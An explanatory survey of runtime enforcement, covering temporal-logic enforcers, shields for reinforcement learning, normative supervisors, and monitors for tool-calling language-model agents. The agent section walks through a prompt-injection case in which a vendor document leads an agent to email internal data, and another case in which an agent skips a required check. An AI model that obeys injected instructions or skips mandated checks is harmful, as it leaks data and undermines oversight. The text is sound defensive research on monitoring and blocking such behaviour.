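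If a finite automaton can express a rule, an algorithm can determine whether the rule is enforceable, though the check may need a lot of computation. The rule about undoing actions is more complex because the monitor has to store a list of any length. Basin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide enforceability for every rule of that more complex type.

### Enforcers that start actions

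To enforce the rule about breaches, the block must be able to send the report itself. In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), Hublet, Lima and colleagues built an enforcer called WhyEnf that can start actions as well as stop them. They sort events into those WhyEnf can suppress, those it can cause and those it can only observe.

Whether a rule is enforceable depends on this classification. To enforce "whenever A happens, B must happen", the enforcer must be able to suppress A or cause B. If A is a breach that has already occurred, the enforcer can't suppress it, so it must be able to cause B, the report.

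WhyEnf can suppress an action before it happens or cause another action in response. If it could not suppress an event, it can cause a corrective action afterward. It can also act just before any clock tick, even if the system has done nothing, which lets it enforce deadlines.

Hublet and colleagues demonstrate this with the right to erasure in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Their version of the rule requires a system to delete data within 30 days of a user's request. They write it in metric first-order temporal logic, a language for stating rules about events, the data involved in them and the time between them:

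□ ∀c, d, u. (deletion_request(c, d, u) → ◇<sub>[0,30]</sub> delete(c, d, u))

The symbol □ means "always", and ◇<sub>[0,30]</sub> means "at some point in the next 30 days". The variables stand for a category of data c, an item of data d and a user u. So whenever a user requests the deletion of an item, the system has to delete that same item within 30 days. WhyEnf enforces the rule as follows:

1. On day 10, a user asks the system to delete an item. WhyEnf can't suppress the request and does not yet need to act. It stores an obligation to delete the item within 30 days.
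2. Before each tick of the clock, WhyEnf updates the time remaining, which is 29 days on day 11 and 1 day on day 39. It sends no command, so the system still has the chance to delete the item without being forced to.
3. On day 40, no time remains and the item is still there. Just before the clock moves on, WhyEnf commands the system to delete it.
4. WhyEnf removes the obligation. When the system next does something, on day 50, there is nothing left to correct.

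An enforcer could handle the breach in the same way, by letting staff report it and sending a report itself only if the deadline was about to pass. Waiting makes the enforcer transparent, because it does not interfere with staff who would have reported on time.

WhyEnf requires a deadline for any action it may have to cause, because a duty without one has no last moment at which it must be fulfilled. It can handle some rules that offer a choice, such as "either do A now or do B eventually", but if B has not happened yet, it causes A immediately. This satisfies the rule but may be unnecessary, since B might have happened later. Hublet and colleagues proved that in their framework only safety properties can have a transparent enforcer.

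The enforcer also has to be fast. The time between two ticks must be longer than the worst-case time for the system's processing, the enforcer's processing and a message's round trip. Developers must also connect the abstract events in the rules to what the software does. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, by Hublet, Basin and colleagues, describes this as a separate task of making each action report the right event. If part of the program deletes data without reporting a "delete" event, the enforcer will not take that deletion into account.

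EnfGuard, the successor to WhyEnf, can also count and compare events. For example, it can enforce a rule that the system must raise an alert when one data center's servers have restarted unusually often in the past 30 minutes. Hublet and colleagues report that EnfGuard is up to 30 times faster than earlier work and can process between 1,000 and 10,000 events per second on realistic rules, which is fast enough for many business systems.

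Physical duties are harder to enforce in this way. Deleting a file or sending a report takes one command, but rescuing a swimmer takes many steps. If the enforcer waited until the swimmer was about to drown before ordering the rescue, the robot would arrive too late. To work out when the robot must leave, the enforcer needs a model of the surroundings, like the one a shield uses to plan ahead.

### Rules for agents that call tools

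Developers have recently begun to put runtime monitors around language-model agents. In these agents, a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as functions that read files, send emails or transfer money. The model only proposes each call, and ordinary software executes it, so a monitor can check the call before it runs.

Language-model agents need monitors partly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. The agent may treat these instructions as a request from its user. Developers can train or instruct the model to ignore them, but it may still follow them. A monitor outside the model can then block the resulting action.

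Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present an engine called FORGE that works in this way. Its rules are in Datalog, a logical language that researchers originally developed for querying databases. One rule prevents an agent from leaking private data:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

FORGE blocks an action if it sends something outside the organization, may have been influenced by untrusted content, and may carry sensitive information. Other rules define the last two conditions. An event counts as influenced by untrusted content, or "tainted", if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Sensitive information spreads from event to event in the same way.

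Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a document from a vendor, and the document contains a hidden instruction to email internal data to an attacker. FORGE applies the rule in these steps:

1. The agent reads the vendor's document, and FORGE records the contents as untrusted input.
2. The agent follows the hidden instruction and reads an internal file. FORGE records the contents as sensitive input.
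3. The agent proposes an email to an outside address. Before anything is sent, FORGE records that the email is an external message and that it depends on both the document and the file.
4. FORGE derives that the email is tainted, because it depends on the document, and that it has a secret, because it depends on the file.
5. All three conditions now hold, so FORGE blocks the email and returns an explanation to the agent.

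The same rule would have allowed the email if the agent had read only public documents. The decision depends on what the agent did earlier, as in Schneider's example of a program that has read a file. But FORGE can trace influence through a long chain of messages and tools.

Palumbo and colleagues define the order of events so that anything the agent observed before acting counts as a possible influence on the action. FORGE doesn't determine whether the email contains the secret, so the rule could also block a harmless email that the agent wrote after reading the two files. This is a cautious way to protect secrets, but it will sometimes stop useful work.

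FORGE can also express the rule about approvals. It blocks a protected action if there is no record of an approval:

`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

Datalog treats anything that FORGE can't derive from its records as false. This is safe for approvals, because FORGE blocks an action if its approval record is missing. But it also means that FORGE treats an untrusted document as harmless if nobody has labeled it as untrusted. Rule writers therefore have to consider what each rule does when information is missing.

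### Comparing the engines

Some engines check each tool call in isolation. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places AgentSpec and Progent in this group and argues that such engines can't enforce rules that depend on earlier events. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes Progent's rules as covering only single calls. By its account, a language model writes the rules for each task and, because of this limit, rewrites them after every call based on what the tool returned. Both papers present engines that compete with the ones they describe.

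VIGIL checks rules about the whole run so far. Li and colleagues illustrate this with software that analyzes video from a moving car. One tool estimates how the camera moved, and another uses the estimate to find moving objects such as pedestrians. A rule requires the agent to check the estimate before using it, but the agent skips the check. Every call looks normal and the final result passes its format check, but the result may be wrong because the agent never checked the estimate.

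VIGIL catches this by tracking which tool produced the estimate and which tool is about to use it. It translates the history and the rule into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether they can all be true together. Here they can't, because the rule requires an earlier check of that estimate and the history contains none. VIGIL blocks the call, and the contradiction shows which call was responsible.

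Unlike FORGE and VIGIL, Sapien writes a new rule set for each task. Tiffany and colleagues argue that fixed rules don't suit a general-purpose assistant. An agent needs to send money if the user asks it to refund someone, but not if the user asks for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow the transfer in both cases or forbid it in both.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a pattern of permitted calls. For the refund, the agent must first list the recent transactions. It may then send money only to a sender listed there, and only in the amount that person sent. The model that writes the rules never reads emails or web pages, so an attacker can't use them to influence it. But if the user's request is vague, the rules will be broad and may permit harmful calls.

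Some tasks depend on outside content, such as "complete the items on my to-do list". For such tasks, Sapien leaves a gap in the rule set and fills it once the agent has fetched the content. It can also ask a language model a yes-or-no question about an individual call, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document.

| Engine | What its rules can express | Whether a language model judges conditions | Results its developers report |
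|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Conditions on an action and on everything that may have influenced it | Only if the rule's author adds a classifier | On the AgentDojo benchmark, about as secure as information-flow control, with more tasks completed |
| VIGIL | The order of events, the values in each call and how data passes between calls | No, a solver checks the rules | Detected 95.8 percent of violations in 152 labeled runs, and 89.6 percent of its alarms were correct |
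| Sapien | Permitted sequences of calls, with limits based on earlier results | Sometimes, for conditions that code can't check | Ruled out 93–95 percent of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85 percent on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks |

These results don't show which engine is best, because they measure different things. VIGIL's figures measure how well it recognizes violations in runs by real agents. Sapien was tested on the assumption that an attacker controls the agent completely, and an attack counts as ruled out only if the rules permit no way of carrying it out. Sapien's weaker results on Toolathlon suggest that tight rules are harder to write for long tasks. Even there, Sapien ruled out about twice as many attacks as a simple list of permitted tools.

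The evidence that rules should cover more than one call is stronger. Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with engines including AgentSpec and Progent on the 152 labeled runs. VIGIL scored 15.8 points higher than the best competitor on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of violations detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Li and colleagues chose the comparison, but the theory also gives reason to expect an advantage, because a monitor can't enforce "never delete a record without approval" unless it keeps track of whether anyone approved the deletion.

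Using a language model to judge a condition lets the rules cover more, but it weakens the guarantee. No simple program can determine whether a summary is faithful, so a rule about faithfulness needs a judge of this kind. Tiffany and colleagues describe these checks as best-effort, and they limit the risk by asking the model about specific values in one call rather than whether the agent is behaving well in general.

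All three engines are much better at enforcing prohibitions than duties. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien does not intervene if an attacker persuades the agent to stop working, because the agent makes no forbidden call. FORGE permits or blocks the actions an agent proposes, so it has nothing to check if the agent proposes none. VIGIL's rules can include duties that the agent has to fulfill at a later step, but VIGIL checks these when the run ends, too late to do more than report a failure.

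An engine for language-model agents could use the method of WhyEnf and EnfGuard and make a required call itself when a deadline approached. This would work well for deleting a file, because the original request identifies the file. Reporting a breach would be harder, because the engine could not rely on the agent that had failed to report it, and someone or something else would have to write the report.

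## Shields synthesized from temporal logic

A runtime block that checks only whether the next action breaks a rule can act too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car heading towards a cliff. Once the car is a meter from the edge at full speed, it will go over even if it brakes. The block has to slow the car down much earlier, even though driving on for another second at that point would not take it over the edge. Shields are therefore designed to keep the agent out of every state from which its surroundings could force it to break a rule.

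An algorithm computes the shield before the agent starts work, using a formal statement of the rules and a model of what the agent's environment can do. Researchers call this synthesis because nobody has to program the shield's decisions by hand.

### Stating rules in temporal logic

Designers often write the rules in linear temporal logic, which describes a run of the system as an endless series of steps. At each step, basic statements such as "the valve is open" are true or false. The logic combines these statements with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time, mainly G ("always"), X ("next") and F ("eventually"). G and F mean the same as □ and ◇ in the rule about deleting data, but without the 30-day limit.

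A rule for the robot at the bridge could use all three:

G(fall → (X alarm ∧ F rescued))

Whenever someone falls into the water, the robot must sound an alarm at the next step and eventually get the person out. The alarm requirement is a safety property, and the rescue requirement is a liveness property. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields enforce only safety properties, so a designer would have to replace "F rescued" (eventually rescued) with a deadline. For example, "X rescued ∨ XX rescued ∨ XXX rescued", where each X means one step later, gives the robot three steps.

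### Shields for hardware

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues first proposed shields for computer hardware in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). A controller may be too complex for engineers to verify completely, but a small shield attached to its output can still enforce a few critical rules.

Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time. Both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Both must also have red for a step before green passes from one road to the other. A shield that always showed red on both roads would obey all three rules, so Bloem and colleagues also require minimum interference, which means the shield may change the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible.

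The monitors that Schneider and Ligatti studied don't suit a traffic light, which can't halt or hold back a signal until later events show whether the signal was safe. The shield has to put out a permitted signal in the same time step. It intervenes as soon as the controller's output would lead to a state from which nothing could guarantee compliance with the rules, even if the controller hasn't broken a rule yet.

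After a correction, the shield can't determine which permitted signal the controller should have given, so it tracks every possibility and rules some out as more signals arrive. Bloem and colleagues limit each correction to a fixed number of steps, k. If the controller makes a second error during that time, the shield keeps enforcing the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the controller's output. This design assumes that errors are rare, which is reasonable for a well-tested controller, but a learning agent that is still exploring may propose forbidden actions all the time.

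### Constructing a shield for a learning agent

Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Their construction has five steps:

1. **Translate the rules into an automaton.** Like Schneider's security automata, it has a state that records everything the rules depend on. Breaking a rule moves it to an error state.
2. **Write the abstraction as a second automaton.** This describes what the environment might do after each action. It must include everything the real environment can do, though it may include more. It can leave out whatever is irrelevant to safety, such as a delivery drone's destination.
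3. **Combine the two automata into a game.** Each state of the game pairs a state of the rules with a state of the abstraction. At each turn, the environment makes a move that the abstraction allows, and the agent then picks an action. The agent wins if the rules are never broken. This is called a safety game.
4. **Find the winning region, W.** The algorithm works backward from the error states, which it marks as dangerous. It then marks every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent with only actions leading to dangerous states. It repeats this until it finds no more. The states that remain unmarked form W.
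5. **Filter the agent's actions.** While the agent runs, the shield keeps track of the current state of the game. It lets an action through if the next state is in W, and otherwise replaces it with an action that keeps the game in W.

If g is the current state of the game, l the latest observation, a the proposed action and δ the function that gives the next state, the last step amounts to:

- shield(g, l, a) = a if δ(g, l, a) is in W
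- shield(g, l, a) = a′ otherwise, where a′ is an action for which δ(g, l, a′) is in W.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the backward computation with a drone flying near a building in a southwest wind. The drone moves first, and the wind may then push it off course. The algorithm first marks the cells where the wind can cause a crash on the next move, whichever way the drone tries to fly. It then marks the cells where the wind can force a crash within two moves, and then within three. A drone can therefore be in a marked cell while still some distance from the building. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

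This game models the wind as an opponent trying to crash the drone. A shield that defeats this opponent also works against every other wind pattern the abstraction allows. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same method for probabilistic models. Designers replace each chance event with a choice by the opponent to get a worst-case guarantee.

### Correctness and minimal interference

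Alshiekh and colleagues prove that with their shield, the agent never breaks the rules as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The proof follows from the definition of the winning region, W. The game has to start in W, or no shield exists. From any state in W, whatever the environment does, at least one action leads to a state in W. The shield therefore always has an action to permit, and the game never leaves W. All error states lie outside W, so the agent never reaches one.

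This proof does not depend on how the agent makes decisions, so the guarantee holds equally for an untrained agent that picks actions at random and one that has finished learning.

The second result is minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if every correct shield would have to block it. Suppose the shield blocks an action because it would lead out of W. From there, the environment could force a violation within finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues describe another environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which everything the abstraction allows has some chance of happening. In that environment, taking the blocked action would carry some chance of a violation whatever the agent did later. The real environment could be this one, so every correct shield has to block the action.

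A shield's interference is minimal only relative to a given abstraction. If a drone's abstraction allows for a hurricane at any moment, W may contain only states in which the drone stays on the ground. The shield would then prevent every delivery, even though it interfered as little as that abstraction permits.

Neither result requires the agent to learn the rules, and it may never learn them. Training can penalize each proposal that the shield replaces, but the agent may still make such proposals. If training instead credits the proposal with the reward that the replacement earned, the agent has no reason to avoid forbidden proposals, because the shield replaces them all with safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

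### The water tank

Their main example is a 100-liter hot-water tank. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way. The agent learns to save energy by choosing when to open and close the inflow valve. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 liters flow out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

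In linear temporal logic, with one step per second, the rules are:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The first line sets the limits on the water level. The second means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps. The third is the same rule for opening the valve.

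The automaton for these rules needs six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or at least three. The abstraction has 100 states, one for each liter, so there are 600 combinations. The game adds one state for a broken rule and one for an environment that no longer matches the abstraction, which makes 602. The automaton treats the level as safe only from 1 to 99 liters, which leaves a small margin.

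Suppose the valve has been closed for a while and the agent proposes to open it. It must then stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 liters flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the level rises by 6 liters. Opening the valve at 93 liters is safe because the level can reach at most 99. Above 93 liters, the tank might exceed its limit, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve.

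A block that checked only the next second would permit the agent to open the valve at 96 liters, because the level could rise no higher than 98 in that time. If the level did reach 98, leaving the valve open might take it to 100, and closing the valve after only one second would break the rule about wear. By permitting the agent to open the valve, the block would have left it with no safe action.

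Low levels work in a similar way. Once the agent closes the valve, the valve has to stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 liters may flow out. The level must not fall below 1 liter, so the agent may close the valve only at 4 liters or above. If the valve is closed and free to move, the agent can leave it closed for another second if the level is at least 2 liters. Below that, another second might take the level under 1 liter, so the valve has to open. Even in the worst case, an open valve lets in as much water as flows out, so the level stops falling.

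Alshiekh and colleagues give the limits of 93 and 4 liters. The same arithmetic gives the other limits in this table:

| State of the valve | Water level | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for at least three seconds | Below 2 liters | Only opening it |
| Closed for at least three seconds | 2 to 93 liters | Either setting |
| Closed for at least three seconds | Above 93 liters | Only keeping it closed |
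| Open for at least three seconds | Below 4 liters | Only keeping it open |
| Open for at least three seconds | 4 to 97 liters | Either setting |
| Open for at least three seconds | Above 97 liters | Only closing it |
| Changed less than three seconds ago | Any permitted level | Only keeping the new setting |

### When a veto becomes a command

If the level falls below 2 liters while the valve is closed, the shield opens the valve, even if the agent always proposes to keep it closed. It then holds the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters. If water keeps flowing out as fast as it flows in, the level may never reach 4 liters, in which case the agent never regains control of the valve. The shield only removes actions from a list, but when one action is left, it determines what the agent does.

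A shield can enforce a duty with a deadline, which a monitor that can only halt a program can't. The agent in a safety game must pick an action at every step, and the shield can veto doing nothing. At the bridge, it could rule out standing idle, along with every other action that would make the robot too late to reach a swimmer. The mathematics does not address the moral question of whether a robot acting under such a veto is still only refraining from harm.

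Worst-case reasoning can also leave the robot with no shield. Suppose the rules require it to rescue every swimmer in time and never to push anyone off the bridge. An opponent who controlled the other people could keep the bridge occupied while someone drowned on the far side. The robot therefore cannot guarantee that it will obey both rules, even if this situation would almost never arise in practice.

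### Shields that allow some risk

Könighofer and colleagues discuss the same problem for drones. A drone may be unable to rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies very erratically. Sensors also sometimes fail, and a model that ignores this is too optimistic, but a model in which an opponent can make any sensor fail at any time may leave the drone no safe action.

Probabilistic shields therefore limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out. They usually look only a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon. Without a horizon, even a tiny risk at each step adds up to near certainty. A drone with a 1 percent chance of crashing on each flight has a 63 percent chance of crashing within 100 flights. Designers can base the horizon on the mission length or battery life.

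Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, calculate a risk for each action. This is the lowest probability of a violation within the horizon that the agent can still achieve after taking the action, if it makes the safest choices from then on. The shield permits an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. (This δ has nothing to do with the transition function above.) If δ is 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and if δ is 0, it permits everything. With a δ of 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

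Because this threshold is relative, the agent always has at least one permitted action. But the risk that the shield permits varies greatly with the risk of the safest action. If the safest action has a 2 percent risk, a δ of 0.5 permits risks of up to 4 percent. If the safest action has a 30 percent risk, the same δ permits risks of up to 60 percent. If one action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any, unless δ is 0.

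Könighofer and colleagues use an absolute threshold in their 2025 review. An action is safe if its risk within the horizon is at most ε, such as 5 percent. An absolute threshold is easier to explain to someone who has to approve the system, but the agent can reach a state where every action's risk exceeds ε. The designer then needs a fallback, such as landing the drone or taking the least risky action.

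A short horizon can also bring back the problem of acting too late. Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The shield looked ten steps ahead. In mazes with three or four ghosts, this was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded before finishing the game. A longer horizon would need more computation, and errors in the model of the ghosts' behavior would build up over more steps.

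### Whether past risks count

A threshold for each decision doesn't necessarily limit the risk of the whole mission. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a task of four steps. At each step, the agent chooses between action A, which carries no risk of a violation, and action B, which carries a 10 percent risk. The probability of a violation over the four steps must not exceed 10 percent, so the agent can take B at most once.

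Suppose the agent has completed the first step without a violation and now proposes B. Könighofer and colleagues consider three rules for the shield:

- **Permit B.** If the agent chooses A from then on, the risk that still lies ahead is only 10 percent.
- **Permit B only if the agent chose A at the first step.** This counts the risk that the agent has already taken, even though nothing went wrong.
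- **Forbid B.** The agent can never take a risk, although taking one would have satisfied the requirement.

They adopt the first rule. It matches the principle behind shields without probabilities, which permit any action after which the agent can still satisfy the requirement. But the shield applies the same test at every step, so it will let the agent choose B all four times. The probability of a violation is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, more than three times the limit.

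The second rule keeps the total within the limit, but Könighofer and colleagues object that such rules are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious. Forbidding B would work in this example, but in general this approach can block every action even when a safe policy exists.

Jansen and colleagues consider another cautious approach, which is to assume that the agent will later make the most dangerous permitted choices. In the four-step task, even choosing A first would then count as too risky, because the agent might choose B at the other three steps, with a 27 percent chance of a violation. The shield would block both actions at the start. Jansen and colleagues warn that such a shield can leave the agent with no permitted actions.

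The first rule is defensible if the threshold is meant to make each decision reasonable given where the agent is now, but it isn't enough if a regulator has set a limit on risk for the whole flight. "A shield with a 10 percent threshold" could describe either rule, so anyone who relies on the figure needs to know which risks it includes.

### Deadlines and recharging

Recent work has used shields to make robots carry out tasks on time. But if a duty has no deadline, a shield still has to rely on the agent to fulfill it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that it can help to assume the agent sometimes picks an action at random, because it will then eventually reach the goal, though that might take a very long time.

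Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce deadlines while the agent is still learning. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the operators and can describe continuous quantities such as position. In one of their simulations, a robot has to monitor an area but also recharge regularly at one of two moving stations:

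G<sub>[0,210]</sub> F<sub>[0,90]</sub>(Charger₁ ∨ Charger₂)

At every time step from 0 to 210, the robot must reach a charger within the next 90 steps. This requirement covers a whole learning episode, which is one of the robot's many 300-step training attempts.

Their method doesn't solve a safety game. It uses a control barrier function, a number that should never fall below zero. For a single charger, this number is the time the robot has to spare:

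spare time = time left − worst-case distance ÷ (robot's top speed − strongest disturbance)

The worst-case distance assumes the charger moves away at its top speed until the deadline. Suppose the robot has 60 steps left and the charger is 20 meters away and can move 0.1 meters per step. The worst-case distance is 20 + 60 × 0.1 = 26 meters. If the robot can move 1 meter per step and wind can slow it by 0.2 meters per step, the journey could take up to 26 ÷ 0.8 = 32.5 steps. The robot has 27.5 steps to spare and can carry on monitoring for now.

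As the spare time shrinks, the controller adds the smallest correction it can to the agent's own steering. The robot turns towards the charger when it needs to, and the agent regains full control once all the tasks are done. If there are several tasks, the method first finds an order in which the robot can complete them all, then acts on the most pressing deadline. An enforcer would need this calculation to decide when a robot must set off to rescue a swimmer.

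The robot met the recharging rule in 99.56 percent of cases during training. In a harder simulation, it also had to visit two randomly moving targets during set periods and stay at each for ten steps. It met these rules in 95.2 percent of cases. In both simulations, the robot earned less reward than an unconstrained one because it had to leave the area it was monitoring.

Most of the failures were late arrivals. If the robot can't move fast enough to satisfy the barrier condition, the controller relaxes the condition, and Yüksel and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting delay. Arriving slightly late may not matter much to a robot with some battery left, but it could be fatal to a swimmer. A safety game would have ruled out late arrivals as long as its abstraction held, but it would have needed a finite model of the robot and everything moving around it. The new method handles continuous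 movement, though its calculations assume the robot can move in any direction without turning first.

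## Normative supervisors and moral shields

A shield exists only if the agent can always obey its rule set. Human norms often don't meet this condition, because a law may forbid something and then list exceptions, two duties may conflict, and some rules apply only to people who have already broken another rule. Researchers who build normative supervisors argue that a runtime block therefore needs a logic designed for norms, not just a list of states to avoid.

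*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses a well-known puzzle in which Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must murder him gently. Philosophers call the second rule a contrary-to-duty obligation because it takes effect when another obligation is violated. Once Smith commits the murder, a shield built to satisfy both rules is no help, because the whole specification is false whether or not he is gentle. Neufeld and colleagues add that linear temporal logic cannot properly make one obligation depend on the violation of another.

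### Rules that other rules can defeat

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The supervisor uses a version called defeasible deontic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives an example from traffic law: drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. Adding a rule about police officers gives a small rule base with every element of the logic:

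| Rule | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| right turn → proceeding | Strict | A right turn always counts as proceeding |
| red light ⇒ must not proceed | Defeasible | The ban holds unless another rule interferes |
| safe right turn ⇝ may proceed | Defeater | It cancels the ban but does not oblige anyone to turn |
| officer waves ⇒ must proceed | Defeasible, with priority over the ban | It replaces the ban with a duty |

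A theorem prover determines whether a driver has an obligation by first searching for a rule that supports it and whose conditions are true. It then searches for applicable rules that oppose the obligation. The obligation holds only if each opposing rule has lower priority than some applicable rule that supports the obligation.

At a red light with no officer present, a driver who wants to go straight may not proceed, because nothing opposes the ban. If the driver wants to turn right and the road is clear, the defeater applies and the ban has no priority over it, so the prover can no longer derive that proceeding is forbidden. If an officer waves the driver on, the rule about the officer contradicts the ban and has priority over it, so the driver must proceed. Without that priority, the prover would derive neither the ban nor the duty to proceed. If the ban were strict, the defeater could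 not cancel it.

The strict rule in the table is what lawyers and philosophers call a constitutive norm, which defines what counts as what. Such norms matter because other norms often use abstract words. For example, a ban on "proceeding" has no effect on a car whose only actions are "left", "right", "straight" and "stop" until a rule defines which of those actions count as proceeding.

### One decision by the supervisor

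In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached this logic to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man. Eating a "power pellet" makes the ghosts scared for a while, during which Pac-Man earns 200 points for each ghost he eats. The researchers imposed an artificial moral rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, and called the result "vegan" Pac-Man. The rule conflicts with what the agent has learned, because eating ghosts is the best way to raise the score.

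Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2, 3) in the maze and a scared ghost is at (2, 5), two cells to the north. The supervisor handles the next move as follows:

1. The agent sends the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and a list of possible moves.
2. The supervisor translates these into logical facts. It also writes the constitutive norms that apply at this moment. If Pac-Man moved north to (2, 4), the ghost could step into the same cell, so the ghost counts as "in range to the north", and moving north counts as eating it.
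3. The theorem prover, SPINdle, combines the facts with the ban on eating ghosts and derives that moving north is forbidden.
4. The supervisor deletes "north" from the list and returns the rest.
5. The agent picks the remaining move that it expects to earn the most points.

In the terms used for shields, this is pre-shielding. But the supervisor works out the list at every step, whereas a shield is complete before the agent starts. Designers can therefore change the norms while the agent is running, without retraining it or modelling the maze in advance. The supervisor also treats any move that could lead to eating a ghost as a violation, because Pac-Man can't predict where the ghost will go.

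Sometimes the list comes back empty. In one game that Neufeld and colleagues examined, a scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and another was just around the corner to the northwest. Pac-Man could move east, move west or stay put, and any of these might end with him eating a ghost. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. It supposes in turn that each move is obligatory, runs the prover again, and calculates

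score = number of norms applied − number of norms defeated.

It returns the moves with the highest score. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between commands in the Vedas and favored the option that clashes with the fewest norms.

Here all three moves broke the ban, so the supervisor returned all three and left the choice to the agent. The researchers then added a contrary-to-duty obligation, modelled on the gentle murder paradox, that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so while standing still. Moving east or west now broke two norms while stopping broke only one, so the supervisor returned only "stop".

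The score treats every norm as equally important. That does no harm in a game with one or two rules, but a supervisor that counted murder and jaywalking as one violation each would give bad advice.

### Results in Pac-Man

The 2021 tests covered 100 games for each set of norms. Without a supervisor, the agent won 87 percent of its games and ate about 1.7 ghosts per game. With the supervisor and the vegan rule, the agent won 92 percent and ate none.

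The 2022 tests were ten times as long, and the agent had more training. The maze had 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which moved at random. These results are for an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
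| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Vegan, with permission to eat any ghost after the first violation | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.048 / 0.049 |
| Vegan, and never touch a power pellet | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegan, and stay out of the regions around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The vegan rule reduced the number of ghosts eaten in 1,000 games from about 1,740 to about 43, and the agent won almost as many games. Its score fell by about 400 points because it gave up the points for eating ghosts. The earlier run of 100 games had no violations, but it was too short to show how often the agent would break the rule.

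The supervisor's reports on each violation showed that Pac-Man ate forbidden ghosts almost only when he was caught between two of them. In one case he was in a dead end with a single ghost at the exit. Neufeld and colleagues proved that these are the only two situations in the vegan game in which no compliant move exists. They also found that Pac-Man ate one ghost by accident, when he and a blue ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost became scared only after he had committed to the move, so no norm forbade the move when the supervisor checked it.

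The version with a permission is meant to show that the logic can handle exceptions, but it also made violations more common. Pac-Man broke the rule in 55 games, and he ate 97 ghosts because each violation permitted him to eat more. Neufeld and colleagues think the agent learned from the extra points and drifted into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. They suggest withholding rewards that result from a violation.

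Checking a move took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and choosing a lesser evil took 46 milliseconds. This is fast enough for a game with about 50 rules. The results provide little evidence about ethics in a richer setting, and according to the 2021 paper, Pac-Man offers few opportunities to work with meaningful moral norms.

### Norms that need planning

The bottom two rows of the table show what can go wrong when a supervisor filters one move at a time. If Pac-Man has to stay out of whole regions of the maze, he can't win because he can't reach all the food. If he only has to avoid power pellets, he can still win, but he usually lost. The agent had learned its policy without this rule. When its top-ranked move led through a power pellet, the supervisor deleted that move, and the second-ranked move was sometimes to stand still, which the agent could keep doing until a ghost ate it.

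*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes a similar problem for a self-driving car. The car has planned a route along a private road that it may not enter. The supervisor stops it at the entrance, and it has to turn around and find another way. If the street leading to the entrance is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. It could have avoided both violations by taking a different turn earlier, but no norm forbade the turn it took.

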